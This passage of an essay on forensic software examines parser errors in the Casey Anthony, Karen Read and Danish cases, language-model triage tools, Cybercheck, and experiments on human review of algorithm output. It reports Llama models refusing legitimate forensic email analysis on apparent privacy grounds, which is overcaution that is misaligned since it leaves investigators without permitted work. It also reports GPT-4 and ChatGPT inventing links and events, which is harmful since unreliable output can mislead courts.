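| Last visit | 21 March 2008, 15:16:13 | 21 March 2008, 15:16:34 |
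| Visit count | 84 | No entry, which in this format means 1 |

CacheBack had given the chloroform page a time of 15:16:13 and a count of 84. Both values belonged to the MySpace record, which CacheBack had failed to recover. The program had apparently attached them to the chloroform page's address. Wilson sells a rival product, but anyone with the file can repeat the decoding, and Bradley got the same count as Wilson.

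Bradley found his own program's error after testifying for the prosecution on 8 June. He learned during the trial that an earlier report had shown a single visit, so he redesigned part of CacheBack and ran the file again. He told the New York Times (Alvarez, 2011) that he warned prosecutors and police in late June and that the jury never received a correction. Prosecutors gave a different account, according to ABA Journal's *Casey Anthony Prosecutors Defend Their Ethics, Cite Misdirected Email on Software Issues*, saying that Bradley contacted them on 23 June, that both sides agreed four days later to rely on the one-visit analysis, and that the defence used the discrepancy at trial. Bradley's further analysis reached them on 4 July, after he had sent it to a wrong address. The jury acquitted Anthony of murder the next day, before prosecutors could pass the analysis on to the defence.

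The sheriff's office had held two conflicting reports for about 18 months. An examiner could have settled the matter by reading one record, because a page whose first and last visits fall in the same second was almost certainly visited only once.

NetAnalysis got the count right, but it also missed records, recovering about 8,877 of the 9,075 in the file. The sheriff's office also missed evidence that might have helped the prosecution. ClickOrlando reported that the office tried and failed to extract the full browsing history for 16 June 2008, the day when, by Anthony's account, her father woke her while looking for Caylee. Missing records are harder to notice than a wrong number, which may conflict with another report.

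### Karen Read: the search and the browser tab

In the Karen Read case, the parser converted the timestamp correctly, but the experts disagreed about which event it dated. Massachusetts prosecutors accused Read of hitting her boyfriend, the police officer John O'Keefe, with her car and leaving him to die in the snow on 29 January 2022. Her lawyers argued that other people had beaten him inside a nearby house and framed her. Jennifer McCabe, the house owner's sister-in-law, was with Read when she found O'Keefe at about 6 a.m.

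McCabe's phone contained a Google search for "hos long to die in cold". Cellebrite software, which extracts and parses phone data, listed the search with a time of 2:27 a.m. and marked it as deleted. If McCabe searched then, she knew hours before O'Keefe was found that someone was freezing to death. She said she searched after they found him, because Read asked her to. WBUR (2024) reported that a defence lawyer at Read's first trial put the earlier time to McCabe as a fact. That trial ended with a hung jury.

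The defence's digital expert, Richard Green, also dated the search to 2:27. According to Boston 25 News, both Green and a state trooper had asked Cellebrite about the time. Ian Whiffin, a product manager there, tried to reproduce the timestamp on test phones. He found that it recorded when the user brought the browser tab to the front, and that later searches in the same tab did not change it. By his account, McCabe opened the tab at 2:27 to look at youth sports websites and used it again at 6:23 and 6:24 for two misspelt searches about dying in the cold. The phone's record of the tab then paired the last search with the 2:27 timestamp.

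Whiffin repeated the test in front of the jury at the second trial, in 2025. WHDH (2025) reported that he considered the field's name, "last viewed time", misleading, and that Cellebrite had removed the timestamp from its reports in 2023 after his research. He had a reason to defend Cellebrite, his employer, but he said its own report had misled people.

Jessica Hyde, an examiner who testified for the prosecution, agreed with him. Patkin (2025), in *Karen Read trial jurors hear from digital expert about infamous 'hos long'*, reported that she had found several traces of the search on the phone, only one of which carried the 2:27 time. She also rejected the "deleted" label. The record was in a write-ahead log, a file that holds recent changes before the database stores them permanently. The log can contain entries the database has discarded or has yet to store, so finding a record there does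 not show that anyone deleted it.

The defence could point to Hyde's own report, which gave the definitive reason for the 2:27 time as "unknown". The defence also argued that Green had used five tools, Boston 25 News reported, and Whiffin acknowledged under questioning that another company's analysis also gave the earlier time (Daily Hampshire Gazette, 2025). But agreement between parsers is weak evidence here, because several programs can misinterpret the same field in the same way. Whiffin's experiment is stronger evidence because it showed what the phone does when someone opens a tab and searches in it later, and another examiner with a similar phone could repeat it.

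O'Keefe's phone raised a similar problem. It had logged three flights of stairs, which the defence took as a sign that he had entered the house. According to Patkin's *Karen Read murder trial* (2025), Whiffin explained that location data put the phone in a moving vehicle at that time, and that a change in altitude on a hill had probably caused the entry. The health record showed a count of flights, but that count was an inference from sensor data.

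In June 2025 the jury acquitted Read of murder and convicted her only of drunk driving. We can't tell from the verdict which time the jurors accepted for the search, or whether it mattered to them.

### Denmark: lost records and misplaced towers

Denmark's national police used one program to convert phone companies' raw data into the location records that investigators and courts relied on. Faults in that program could therefore affect thousands of cases, whereas a faulty parser in one laboratory may affect a few.

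The police discovered that the program left out some data during conversion. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Denmark Make the Wrong Call on Location Data?*, they corrected this in March 2019, but some records then turned out to link phones to the wrong towers. Privacy International's *Flaws in geolocation data collection jeopardise criminal proceedings in Denmark* adds that the system connected phones to several towers at once, sometimes hundreds of kilometres apart, and misrecorded where some text messages came from.

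Omitting a record can do as much harm as adding a false one. Suppose a man's phone used tower A at 21:00, tower B at 21:40 and tower A again at 22:20, and the towers are 20 kilometres apart. If the parsing software drops the middle record, the timeline shows only tower A, and the man seems to have stayed there all evening. If a house was burgled at 21:40, the missing record would have supported his alibi if the house was near tower A, or been evidence against him if it was near tower B.

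In June 2019 the Danish authorities said they would review up to 10,000 cases from 2012 to 2019. A senior police officer told The Local that nobody could say how many contained errors until the review was finished (*Danish police data error may have caused wrong convictions*, 2019). In August the director of public prosecutions stopped prosecutors from using phone data for two months (The New York Times, *Flaws in Cellphone Evidence Prompt Review of 10,000 Verdicts in Denmark*, 2019). Denmark also released 32 prisoners during the review. Their release does not show that they were innocent, and the 10,000 are cases to check, not wrongful convictions. By February 2021 reviewers had gone through about 5,000 cases (JURIST, *Denmark data protection agency orders police to delete problematic personal data*, 2021).

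An examiner could have found some of these faults without studying the program. Comparing the number of records before and after conversion would expose missing ones. Checking the phone's implied speed would catch others, because a phone recorded at towers 200 kilometres apart within one minute would have to travel at 12,000 km/h. A tower plotted a few streets from its true position would pass both checks. Police would need to carry a phone along a known route and compare the output with that route to find this error.

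A defendant who received only the converted table could not have done any of this, and would also have struggled to rebut any legal presumption that computers work properly.

### Why investigators want language models

Even a perfect parser can leave an investigator with too much to read. The training phone held data from 61 apps in 2,864 databases and 5,870 tables. Company investigations are even larger. The email archive of Enron, a US energy company that collapsed in 2001, contains around 600,000 messages from 158 employees. At 30 seconds a message, one person would need about 5,000 hours, or two and a half working years, to read it all.

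Investigators usually narrow down phone and computer data with keywords. A search for "gun" finds that word but misses a message like "bring what we talked about". A language model can respond to meaning as well as wording, so an investigator can describe the case and ask for messages that may be relevant. Investigators can also use a model to merge records from several apps into one timeline, or to suggest hypotheses, for example that two suspects met before a theft.

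*Scout* (Murtuza, 2025) describes a prototype that ranks seized files so that an investigator can open the most promising ones first. The prototype uses Llama 3.3 for network traffic, Hermes 3 for emails and documents, and other models for pictures and video. It first transcribes audio with Whisper, discussed in the previous section, so any invented sentence in the transcript goes to the language model as if someone had said it.

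In small demonstrations, Scout identified a document with a creation date in the future and summarised meetings and purchases in the Enron emails. Smaller models often gave wrong results and added information that was not in the data. The Llama models often refused to analyse the emails, apparently because the task looked like an invasion of privacy, so Murtuza switched to Hermes 3. Murtuza did not report accuracy figures, reasoning that the output varies from run to run. That variation is a reason to run the test many times and report the spread. Without such figures, it is unknown how much evidence Scout misses.

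Murtuza warns that the tool will miss some files and says investigators must still examine all the remaining ones. If they do, the tool doesn't reduce the total amount of reading, but they may find the important file on the first day instead of the fortieth, which can matter a great deal when a victim is still missing.

### How reliable the models were in tests

Khatiwala and colleagues could measure errors better because Cellebrite had published solutions for the competition phone. They converted the phone's databases to text, gave 2,000 rows to OpenAI's GPT-4, and asked it to extract items such as names, email addresses, times and searches. They linked these items in a graph and compared the results with Cellebrite's solutions and an expert analysis.

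| Stage | Correct | Total | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items extracted | 40 | 42 | 95% |
| Records after merging related items | 24 | 26 | 92% |
| Links between items | 68 | 72 | 94% |

With two errors in only 42 items, the true error rate could plausibly be anything from under 1% to about 16%. The paper also reports 100% recall (the share of relevant items that the model found), but the calculation assumes that the model missed nothing. The test is therefore some evidence of how often the model reports false findings, but very little evidence of how often it misses relevant items.

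All four wrong links were among the 29 that tied a time or an email address to an app. The other 43, such as those between a search and its time, were correct. In one error, GPT-4 linked an email address to Twitter although no log on the phone supported the link. Both were present in the data, but the model had inferred a relationship from their appearing together.

Khatiwala and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate its confidence in each item from 1 to 10 and discarded those below 5. They also gave every item an identifier that leads back to its database, table and row. This safeguard is valuable only if someone follows the identifier and reads the row. In one of the paper's examples, the raw value contains the account name "heisenbergercarro", but the extracted address begins "heisenbergcarro" and has a confidence of 10. This may be a typing error in the paper, which elsewhere gives the longer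 spelling for the extracted address. In a real case, two missing letters could lead police to request the records of a stranger's account.

The researchers found the false links only by checking the graph against known answers, which investigators don't have in a live case. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models would probably extract items more accurately, but they still couldn't read metadata that the phone no longer holds. When nothing shows which app a time belongs to, the model should report the app as unknown.

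Sudhakaran and Kshetri (2026), in *AI Agents vs. Human Investigators*, compared ChatGPT with forensic researchers at their own laboratory on about 20 cases or prompts. The material included 20 memory dumps (copies of a device's working memory), 10 infected with malware and 10 clean. ChatGPT flagged harmless system processes as malicious, mistook normal maintenance for suspicious activity, and named attackers from email headers that a sender can forge. When asked to reconstruct a user's actions from incomplete Android memory, it filled the gaps with events that were not in the data, while the human examiners noted that data was missing.

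These examples are useful, but they don't show how often such errors occur. The study uses material labelled in advance and says it will quantify the errors, yet it reports no error rates. It does not specify which version of ChatGPT was tested, and one prompt asked for a whole memory analysis in a single vague sentence. The laboratory's own researchers checked the output, apparently knowing that it came from ChatGPT. The study also reports, without figures, that people and ChatGPT did better together than either did alone.

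### Three errors that need different checks

A reviewer who looks only for invented facts will overlook other mistakes that matter as much.

| Error | Example | Check that can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | An event in a timeline gap where the phone has no data | Find the source record for every entry |
| Missed evidence | A relevant email that the model refused to analyse or ranked last | Plant known items, and read a random sample of what the model left out |
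| True quotation, wrong meaning | "I'm going to kill him", from a chat about a video game | Read the whole conversation and look for independent records |

Invented facts are the easiest errors to catch, since an entry without a source record cannot go into a report. A misread quotation is harder to catch because the words are on the phone and the link leads to them, so a hurried reviewer may check no further. The misdating of McCabe's search was a mistake of this kind, although no language model was involved. The phone had stored both the search record and the time, but the time did not belong to the search.

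Missed evidence is the hardest error to rule out. Suppose a model leaves 100,000 files unflagged, and an examiner reads 300 of them at random without finding anything relevant. A standard rule of thumb divides 3 by the sample size to estimate the highest rate of relevant files that is reasonably consistent with this result. Here that rate is 1%, so up to 1,000 of the unflagged files could be relevant. The sample is worth taking because it would expose a model that had failed badly, but it cannot show that the phone contains nothing else of interest. A defence lawyer looking for one message that supports an alibi should be especially wary of a claim that it does.

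### Cybercheck

An examiner can trace the output of a parser, and usually that of a language model, back to data on a device. Cybercheck gave examiners no comparable way to trace its results. Its maker, the Canadian company Global Intelligence, sold Cybercheck reports to American police. The company said its software used publicly available internet data to place a suspect's devices or online accounts near a crime scene at a particular time. Prosecutors used the reports in murder cases, including several in Akron, Ohio.

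Defence lawyers and their experts could not reproduce the results or find out how the software had reached them. NBC News reported in 2024 that a New York judge had barred Cybercheck evidence the year before because prosecutors had not shown that it was reliable or well accepted. An Ohio judge blocked a Cybercheck analysis after the company's founder, Adam Mosher, refused to disclose its methodology.

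A company may have a legitimate interest in keeping its code from competitors, but that doesn't explain why a result should lack supporting records. If a phone connected to a wireless network near a shooting, the phone or the router may have logged it. An examiner could have asked for that log and treated the report as an unsupported claim if nobody could produce it. Police could also have tested the service without seeing any code, by submitting the details of officers' own phones for a past evening when they knew where the phones had been. They could then have submitted the same details a month later to see whether the answer changed.

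## How reviewers respond to a machine's answer: the experiments

Police forces often respond to worries about these tools by saying that a person checks every result. That check makes a tool safer only if the reviewer rejects enough of its wrong answers without rejecting too many of its right ones. Psychologists have measured how well people reject wrong answers and accept right ones, mostly with faces and fingerprints. Most of the people they tested did both poorly, but few were trained examiners.

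### Automation bias and contextual bias

Automation bias, or undue deference to a machine's answer, leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the reviewer accepts a wrong answer, as when a detective confirms the wrong face at the top of a candidate list. In an error of omission, the reviewer misses something because the tool did not flag it, as when an investigator never opens a message that a language model ranked last. Errors of omission are harder to discover because nothing on the screen prompts anyone to look. Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and overrule a tool that is right.

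Contextual bias occurs when case information that is irrelevant to a judgement influences it. A confession, for example, has no bearing on whether two fingerprints have the same ridges. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) describes a 2006 experiment in which fingerprint examiners re-examined prints they had already judged. The examiners changed 17% of their conclusions after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi.

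A similarity score is harder to classify, because it is evidence of how alike two faces are. But if the score makes the faces look more alike to the reviewer, who then reports a strong resemblance as an independent opinion, a court hears the software's result twice and may count it as two pieces of evidence.

### Fingerprint examiners in what they took for casework

People may behave differently when they know they are being tested. In *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (2011), the report behind a much-cited 2012 journal article, Dror and Wertheim avoided this problem by slipping test material into the daily work of 23 fingerprint examiners. All of the examiners did casework and were qualified to testify. Each received 160 marks of medium or low quality, and each mark came with a list of 10 or 20 candidates from a database search, for 3,680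 lists in all. The examiners had to compare the mark with every candidate on its list. About half the lists contained the true match, which the researchers had placed at or near the top or bottom.

The examiners missed 26% of the matches at the top of the ranking and 26% of those at the bottom. The rates in between were slightly higher, but the difference could easily be due to chance. These averages don't show that the examiners relied on the ranking, which should have made them miss more matches lower down. But they spent longer on the first candidate than on the others, and when they made a comparison quickly, they were more likely to miss a match that was not in first place. The ranking therefore seems to have affected them more when they hurried.

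The examiners also made 49 false identifications, which clustered in the first two places on the candidate lists. In 37 of these cases, the examiner had marked more than one candidate on the same list as a match, probably through a slip of the mouse, since at most one could be correct. The other 12 were also concentrated near the top.

One objection is that the software puts the most similar prints first, so the top candidates would be the most tempting in any order. Dror and Wertheim reply that some false identifications occurred on lists where the true match was further down. This is not conclusive, because an examiner can find a lookalike convincing even if a better candidate comes later. Their second experiment gives better evidence: they shuffled the candidates on some of the lists, and the 31 false identifications still tended to fall near the top. They also changed the spread of the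 scores, which had no clear effect on how many matches the examiners missed.

Fewer than one in a thousand comparisons led to these false identifications, but the gallery held the prints of only about 3,000 people, so it would have contained far fewer closely similar prints than the FBI database that produced Brandon Mayfield's name.

### Scores, criminal records and labels

Stewart and Kukucka tested both kinds of bias on 149 members of the public, who played the part of facial examiners. Each saw a security camera picture of a culprit beside three candidates supposedly found by a face search. The candidates were lookalikes the researchers had found online, so all were presumably innocent. In one task, the researchers randomly assigned each candidate a "biometric confidence score" of 98, 90 or 84.

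The scores changed how similar the faces looked to participants, but not whom they picked. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated whichever candidate had the score of 98 at 4.2 on average, the one with 90 at 3.6 and the one with 84 at 3.2. Among the 110 people who identified someone, 34.5% chose the candidate with the highest score, 31.8% the one with the middle score and 33.6% the one with the lowest.

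In the other task, the researchers replaced the scores with invented life histories. Of the 84 people who identified someone, 51.2% chose the man who had supposedly committed similar crimes before. Another 22.6% chose a man described as a former member of the Coast Guard, and 26.2% chose a man said to have been in prison at the time of the crime. The researchers suspect that this last group noticed the prison sentence but not its dates.

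The experiment cannot show that a story sways people more than a number. All the faces with scores were White and all those with life histories were Black, while about 69% of the participants were White. People find faces of another race harder to compare, and difficult comparisons leave more room for bias. All three scores may also have seemed high enough to count as a match. Many participants also paid little attention, and only 21 made fewer than two mistakes on a six-item check of what they had just seen.

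Just as worrying, 74% of participants identified an innocent man in the first task and 57% in the second, even though they could have answered "none of them", which was always correct.

A plain verdict can influence people as well. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, gave 376 volunteers pairs of faces to compare and analysed the answers of 343. Some pairs were labelled "same person" and others "different people", regardless of the truth. Volunteers wrongly judged two different people to be the same person 25% of the time when the pair was labelled "same person" and 17% of the time when it was labelled "different people". Volunteers who saw no labels did so 19% of the time.

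Howard and colleagues examined whether the labels had distracted people from the faces. If so, volunteers should have become worse at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones, but they did not. When the label read "same person", they also recognised more of the true matches (72%, compared with 66% under the other label). The labels changed how much resemblance people required before calling two faces the same. This kind of bias is hard for reviewers to notice because they are still looking carefully and still see real similarities.

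The effect was about the same size whether the volunteers believed a computer or a person had supplied the label, although they were more likely to say they distrusted other people's identifications (18%) than a computer's (8%). So at least part of what we call automation bias may be the influence of any earlier verdict. With or without software, a second examiner who knows the first one's conclusion faces the same risk, as the examiners in the Mayfield case did.

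### People who worked with an accurate algorithm

The labels in that experiment were no better than chance, whereas a good algorithm is usually right. In *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, Carragher and Hancock (2022) tested whether people can improve on an accurate algorithm. Members of the public first judged pairs of faces on their own, then judged further pairs after seeing the algorithm's answer. The researchers told them exactly how accurate the algorithm was and asked them to correct its mistakes.

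In the first experiment, the algorithm was right 97.6% of the time. People who used it improved from 75.5% to 83.5% accuracy, while a comparison group without it stayed at about 75%. Those who used the algorithm accepted some of its mistakes and overruled many of its correct answers, and they still did much worse than it would have done alone.

Later studies repeated the result with other tests. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024) tested 160 people on an easier set of faces. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) tested 129 people on a harder set that they could see for only a few seconds.

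| Experiment | People who had help | Correct without help | Correct with help | Algorithm alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carragher and Hancock, accurate algorithm | 53 | 75.5% | 83.5% | 97.6% |
| Carragher and Hancock, poor algorithm | 46 | 73.9% | 73.6% | 54.8% |
| Carragher and colleagues | 160 | 82.2% | 91.3% | 95.0% |
| Hua and colleagues | 129 | 65.3% | 78.9% | 92.3% |

The second row shows that people do not follow software blindly. An algorithm that was right barely more than half the time did not measurably harm their performance. In a repeat of that experiment, the researchers told participants only that the algorithm would be right on "most" trials, and they still largely ignored the poor algorithm, apparently because they worked out from its answers that it was unreliable.

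People could not tell which particular answers were wrong. In their last experiment, Carragher and Hancock made this as easy as possible by setting an algorithm to fail only on pairs that about nine in ten people, or more, had judged correctly without help. Participants' accuracy on these easy pairs still fell when the algorithm mislabelled them. Overall, they scored 82.9% against the algorithm's 90.5%, though they should have caught its mistakes and deferred to it on the difficult pairs.

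Hua and colleagues' results suggest a reason. Participants judged each pair on their own, said how sure they were, saw the algorithm's answer and then decided again. When they had been guessing, they switched to the algorithm's answer on 30% of trials where it was right and 33% where it was wrong. When they had been certain, they switched on 6.7% of trials in both cases. These percentages include trials on which the person already agreed with the algorithm, so they understate how often people switched when they disagreed with it. Even so, a person's own doubt predicted switching far better than whether the algorithm was right.

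Even when participants called their first answer definite, they were wrong about a quarter of the time. The share of definite answers rose from 34% to 44% after they saw the algorithm's answer. An examiner who tells a court "I am certain" may be certain partly because of the software.

Carragher and colleagues found that some participants did much better than average, and a few reached 100% accuracy with the algorithm's help. Those who trusted the algorithm more than themselves gained more from it, partly because the algorithm was reliable. But participants' confidence in their own ability was not significantly related to how well they performed, so an employer couldn't find the best reviewers by asking who feels suited to the job.

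### Haste, rare mismatches and what the screen shows

Reviewers in real agencies often work quickly. Hua and colleagues showed each pair of faces for two, five or ten seconds. With less time, people did worse alone and followed the algorithm more, changing their decision on 17.7% of trials at two seconds and 14.8% at ten. They did not accept significantly more of the algorithm's errors when hurried, though the researchers had expected them to. This is weak evidence that haste is harmless, because each person saw only two such errors at each speed. An earlier version of the experiment, with easier faces, showed the same general pattern, but it was not statistically significant.

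Most of these experiments used equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs. At a passport desk, though, almost everyone is the person in the photograph, and a reviewer who sees hundreds of matches in a row may stop expecting a mismatch. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which people missed a quarter of the mismatches when mismatches made up half the pairs, but nearly half of the mismatches when they made up only a tenth.

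Mueller and colleagues therefore made only 16 of their 160 pairs mismatches. They used the real answers of an algorithm that judged every pair correctly, and told participants it had been more than 99.9% accurate on similar pairs. Anyone who copied its answers would have scored 100%, but all 110 participants overruled it at least once.

Half the participants saw only "match" or "mismatch" from the algorithm, and the others saw a similarity score and an explanation of the threshold. Both groups improved by about the same amount, but the group that saw only the verdict became more inclined to answer "match", which makes it easier to miss an impostor. That group's confidence also rose equally for every pair, while participants who saw scores stayed more cautious when the score was close to the threshold.

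Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, tested several such changes with an algorithm that was right about 93% of the time. Telling people that its accuracy was 95%, 70% or unknown did not reliably change how well they performed with it. Adding a similarity rating to the algorithm's verdict raised people's accuracy by 1.13 percentage points, but only because they followed more of its correct answers; the rating did not help them notice when the algorithm was wrong.

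Kokje and colleagues also varied how often mismatches occurred. They found no significant effect on accuracy, although people were again more inclined to answer "match" when mismatches were rare. One of the two conditions with rare mismatches had only four mismatched pairs and the other had only two, so a few unusually easy or hard pairs could have determined the result.

These findings complicate the advice to hide scores from reviewers. The scores in Stewart and Kukucka's experiment were random, so any influence they had was harmful. Those in Mueller and colleagues' experiment came from an algorithm that made no mistakes, so reviewers who paid attention to them got accurate information. In casework, a score's value depends on whether the algorithm works well on pictures like the one being examined, and the reviewer often doesn't know whether it does.

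The findings on rare mismatches also come from a setting unlike a criminal investigation. A border officer expects a match because almost every traveller is genuine. On a police candidate list, at most one or two people are the culprit, so true matches are rare. After rejecting hundreds of candidates, an examiner may become too ready to reject the next one. A detective who receives a single name with "93%" beside it never sees the rejected candidates and may expect a match.

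### Practice is not the same as training

The studies of people working with algorithms tested members of the public, and professionals might do better. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested two groups of professionals from the Australian passport office. The task was close to their normal work. Software compared each applicant's photograph with more than a million passport pictures and returned the eight most similar faces. Half the lists contained an older picture of the applicant. Participants had to find it or say that it was missing.

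The task was very difficult. In the first experiment, 36 students got only 45% of answers about adult faces right and 39% of those about children. The second experiment compared 48 untrained people with 24 passport officers who checked such lists as part of their daily work. The officers averaged more than eight years in the job but did no better than the untrained group.

Seven specialist facial examiners did about 20 percentage points better than either group. They spent much of their time on detailed comparisons and had far more training than the officers, and some gave evidence in court. Years of service do not seem to explain their advantage, since on average they had worked at the passport office for only about four years, although two had long experience elsewhere. Seven people are too few to measure the advantage precisely, and the study could not separate the effect of training from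 that of selecting people already good with faces.

Officers who look at thousands of faces rarely find out which of their decisions were wrong, so they have little chance to learn from their mistakes. This may be why practice alone did not help. It is also a reason to ask what a police force means by "trained" when it says that trained staff review its searches. Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2023 report by the US Government Accountability Office, which found that only 5% of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training in it. Across seven federal agencies, untrained users had run nearly 60,000 searches.

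White and colleagues measured skill rather than automation bias. They showed the candidates in random order, so participants could not tell from the list which face the software ranked highest. A skilled examiner may still be influenced. Dror and Wertheim tested qualified experts, whose false identifications still clustered at the top of the list. Stewart and Kukucka cite an experiment with a mock crime scene in which misleading information affected experienced investigators as much as students, but they also cite evidence that facial examiners are more cautious than novices about declaring a match. No experiment described here gave trained facial examiners an algorithm's wrong answer and measured how often they rejected it.

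### Separate judgements merged by a formula

A well-known 2018 result from Phillips and colleagues seems to contradict most of these findings. They reported that the most accurate identifications came from combining one facial examiner with one algorithm. People sometimes cite this as evidence that an expert who reviews a machine's answer will improve it.

As Carragher and Hancock explain, the examiner and the algorithm in that study judged each pair independently, and the researchers then combined the two results in a weighted average. The examiners did not review the algorithm's answers, and nobody had to decide which of the two to believe.

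Suppose an examiner and an algorithm each rate two photographs of different people on a scale from −3 (certainly different) to +3 (certainly the same), and their ratings are averaged. The algorithm wrongly gives +1.5. The examiner, working alone, gives −2, so the average is −0.25 and the combined answer is correctly "different". Now suppose the examiner sees the algorithm's answer first and softens the rating to −1. The average becomes +0.25, and the combined answer is wrong because the algorithm's rating has counted twice, once directly and once through the examiner.

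Asking people to decide first is not enough to get this benefit. Participants in the experiments by Hua and colleagues and Mueller and colleagues answered before they saw the algorithm's answer, but their final answers were still less accurate than the algorithm's. They had to weigh the two answers themselves and did it badly, whereas in the 2018 study the formula weighed the answers. The 2018 study also tested expert examiners, while the later studies tested members of the public, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the formula and how much from the people.

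Merging also works best when people and software make different mistakes, but they often make the same ones. Carragher and Hancock found that the algorithm also tended to give lower scores to the matching pairs that people found hard (a correlation of 0.56). The relationship was weaker for pairs showing different people. A stranger who closely resembles the culprit may therefore fool both, and averaging their answers would not correct the error.

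### When a check adds more errors than it removes

A reviewer who catches some of a machine's mistakes can still make the results worse overall. Suppose software makes 1,000 decisions and 10 are wrong. A reviewer corrects 3 of those 10, which leaves 7, but also overturns 3% of the 990 correct decisions, which adds about 30 errors. The total rises from 10 errors to about 37.

In general, if the software makes *e* errors in *N* decisions, and the reviewer corrects a share *f* of them and wrongly overturns a share *w* of the correct ones, then

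errors after review = *e*(1 − *f*) + (*N* − *e*)*w*.

With 10 errors in 1,000 decisions, the reviewer in the example would reduce the total number of errors only if they overturned fewer than 3 of the 990 correct answers, or about 0.3%. More accurate software makes it harder for the same reviewer to reduce the total, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to overturn by mistake.

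| Errors in 1,000 decisions before review | Errors the reviewer fails to catch | Errors the reviewer adds | Total after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 30 | 37 |
| 30 | 21 | 29 | 50 |
| 100 | 70 | 27 | 97 |
| 300 | 210 | 21 | 231 |

For this reviewer, the break-even point is about 91 errors in 1,000 decisions. The numbers are invented, but if anything they overstate how well people did in the experiments. In Carragher and Hancock's first experiment, the algorithm alone would have made 24 errors per 1,000 decisions, while the people who used it made 165 per 1,000.

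Counting every error equally may still be the wrong way to judge a forensic check. An innocent person may go to jail if a reviewer accepts a false match, whereas if a reviewer overturns a true match, the police lose a lead but may find the culprit another way.

In the original example, suppose half the pairs are true matches and the software's 10 errors are 5 false matches and 5 missed ones. A reviewer who may change any answer, and errs equally in both directions, raises false matches from 5 to about 18, so more innocent people come under suspicion and total errors rise too. If the reviewer may only reject the software's matches, and not add new ones, false matches fall from 5 to an average of 3.5, while missed matches rise from 5 to about 20. Fewer innocent people then come under suspicion, even though total errors more than double.

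In that case the police lose about ten correct leads for each false match they avoid. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. By that ratio, the harm and benefit of this reviewer's checks would almost exactly balance. The comparison is rough, because a lost lead does not always free a guilty person, and a false match does not always lead to an arrest. Still, it shows that the total number of errors is not enough to judge whether a check is worthwhile.

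### The case for removing the human

These results support taking the human out of the decision. If an algorithm has proved highly accurate on pictures like those in question, an untrained person with the power to overrule it will probably make the results worse. The participants had clear instructions, and many knew how accurate the algorithm was, but this was not enough to prevent the problem. Hua and colleagues cite an experiment in which people followed labels on the screen even after the researchers had told them to ignore them, so a written warning is unlikely to solve it.

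Whether human review reduces errors depends heavily on the accuracy of the software. When Carragher and Hancock gave people the poor face-matching algorithm, the software alone was wrong on 45% of the pairs, while the people who used it were wrong on 26%. The algorithms they started from were right on every pair, so Carragher and Hancock had to introduce the mistakes by hand. Police who search with a poor frame from a shop camera can't assume the software will be that accurate.

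The software also makes no decision on its own in an investigative face search. It returns a fixed number of candidates but does not identify any of them as the culprit. If nobody reviewed the list, the police would have to either treat the top candidate as the culprit or set a threshold and accept that many searches would find no one. A strict threshold would be sensible for some uses, but treating the top candidate as the culprit would produce a false match whenever the person sought was not in the gallery.

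The experiments are stronger evidence against giving untrained people the final decision than against expert review. In Kokje and colleagues' first experiment, 30 of 94 participants scored higher than the algorithm when they saw its answers and were told it was 95% accurate. But 30 also scored higher without its help, so their success is not evidence that people and software worked well together. Some were probably very good at comparing faces, and others may have been lucky, since the block had only 48 pairs.

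### How far the results carry over to casework

Several differences between the laboratory and casework suggest that reviewers may do worse in real cases. Stewart and Kukucka point out that their candidates did not look much like the culprit, whereas a search of millions of faces returns much closer lookalikes. They showed three candidates at a time, but real searches may return dozens or hundreds, and longer lists make people less accurate. Security camera pictures are also often lower in quality than the photographs in the tests.

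Other differences may favour real reviewers. Participants recruited online earned a few pounds or dollars and risked nothing by being wrong. An examiner may spend days on one comparison, can consult colleagues, and knows that the result could send someone to prison. But the officers who run police searches are not always examiners, and many are closer to the participants in training. The results with lay people are probably a reasonable warning about a detective who looks over a candidate list between other tasks, but they are a poor estimate of how often a trained facial examiner would fail.

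The studies also used very few examples to measure how people respond to an algorithm's errors. Each participant in Carragher and Hancock's first experiment saw two wrong answers. The gap between aided people and the algorithm is well established, because several studies found it with different people and different faces. How often a reviewer catches a given kind of mistake is much less certain, and it strongly affects the calculation above.

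All of these experiments used faces or fingerprints. Reviewers of transcripts, DNA results or language model summaries may be open to the same influence, but the size of the effect could be quite different. Checking an invented sentence in a transcript against the recording is easier than deciding whether two unfamiliar faces belong to the same person. Nobody can check a DNA likelihood ratio by eye, so an analyst may have no independent impression to weigh against it.

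The participants could also only look at the pictures again, whereas a real reviewer can look for independent evidence, such as the time cards in the Jalil Richardson case, which someone who isn't good at recognizing faces could have read correctly.

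## How to arrange expert review so that it can catch errors

A good review procedure first keeps the examiner's opinion as independent of the software as possible, mainly by controlling what the examiner knows at each step. It ends with a search for evidence that has no connection with the software. For example, time cards could clear Jalil Richardson because they had no connection with the face search.

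| Step | Error it should prevent | Support from forensic work |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Check that the material suits the tool | A strong-looking result from unusable input | Tests on poor images; cases such as Robert Dillon's |
| 2. Examine the crime-scene item alone and record the result | Seeing the suspect's features in a blurred item | The Mayfield inquiry; routine use by Dutch police |
| 3. Show the candidates without scores, in random order | Favouring the software's first choice | Experiments demonstrate the bias, but the remedy is mostly a proposal |
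| 4. Reveal the scores and record any change of mind | An influence that nobody can see afterwards | Proposal |
| 5. Have a second examiner decide without knowing the first result | Agreement out of deference | Casework and retests in firearms and fingerprints |
| 6. Look for evidence from outside the search | A lookalike who fools everyone | Known wrongful arrests |

### The order in which an examiner learns things

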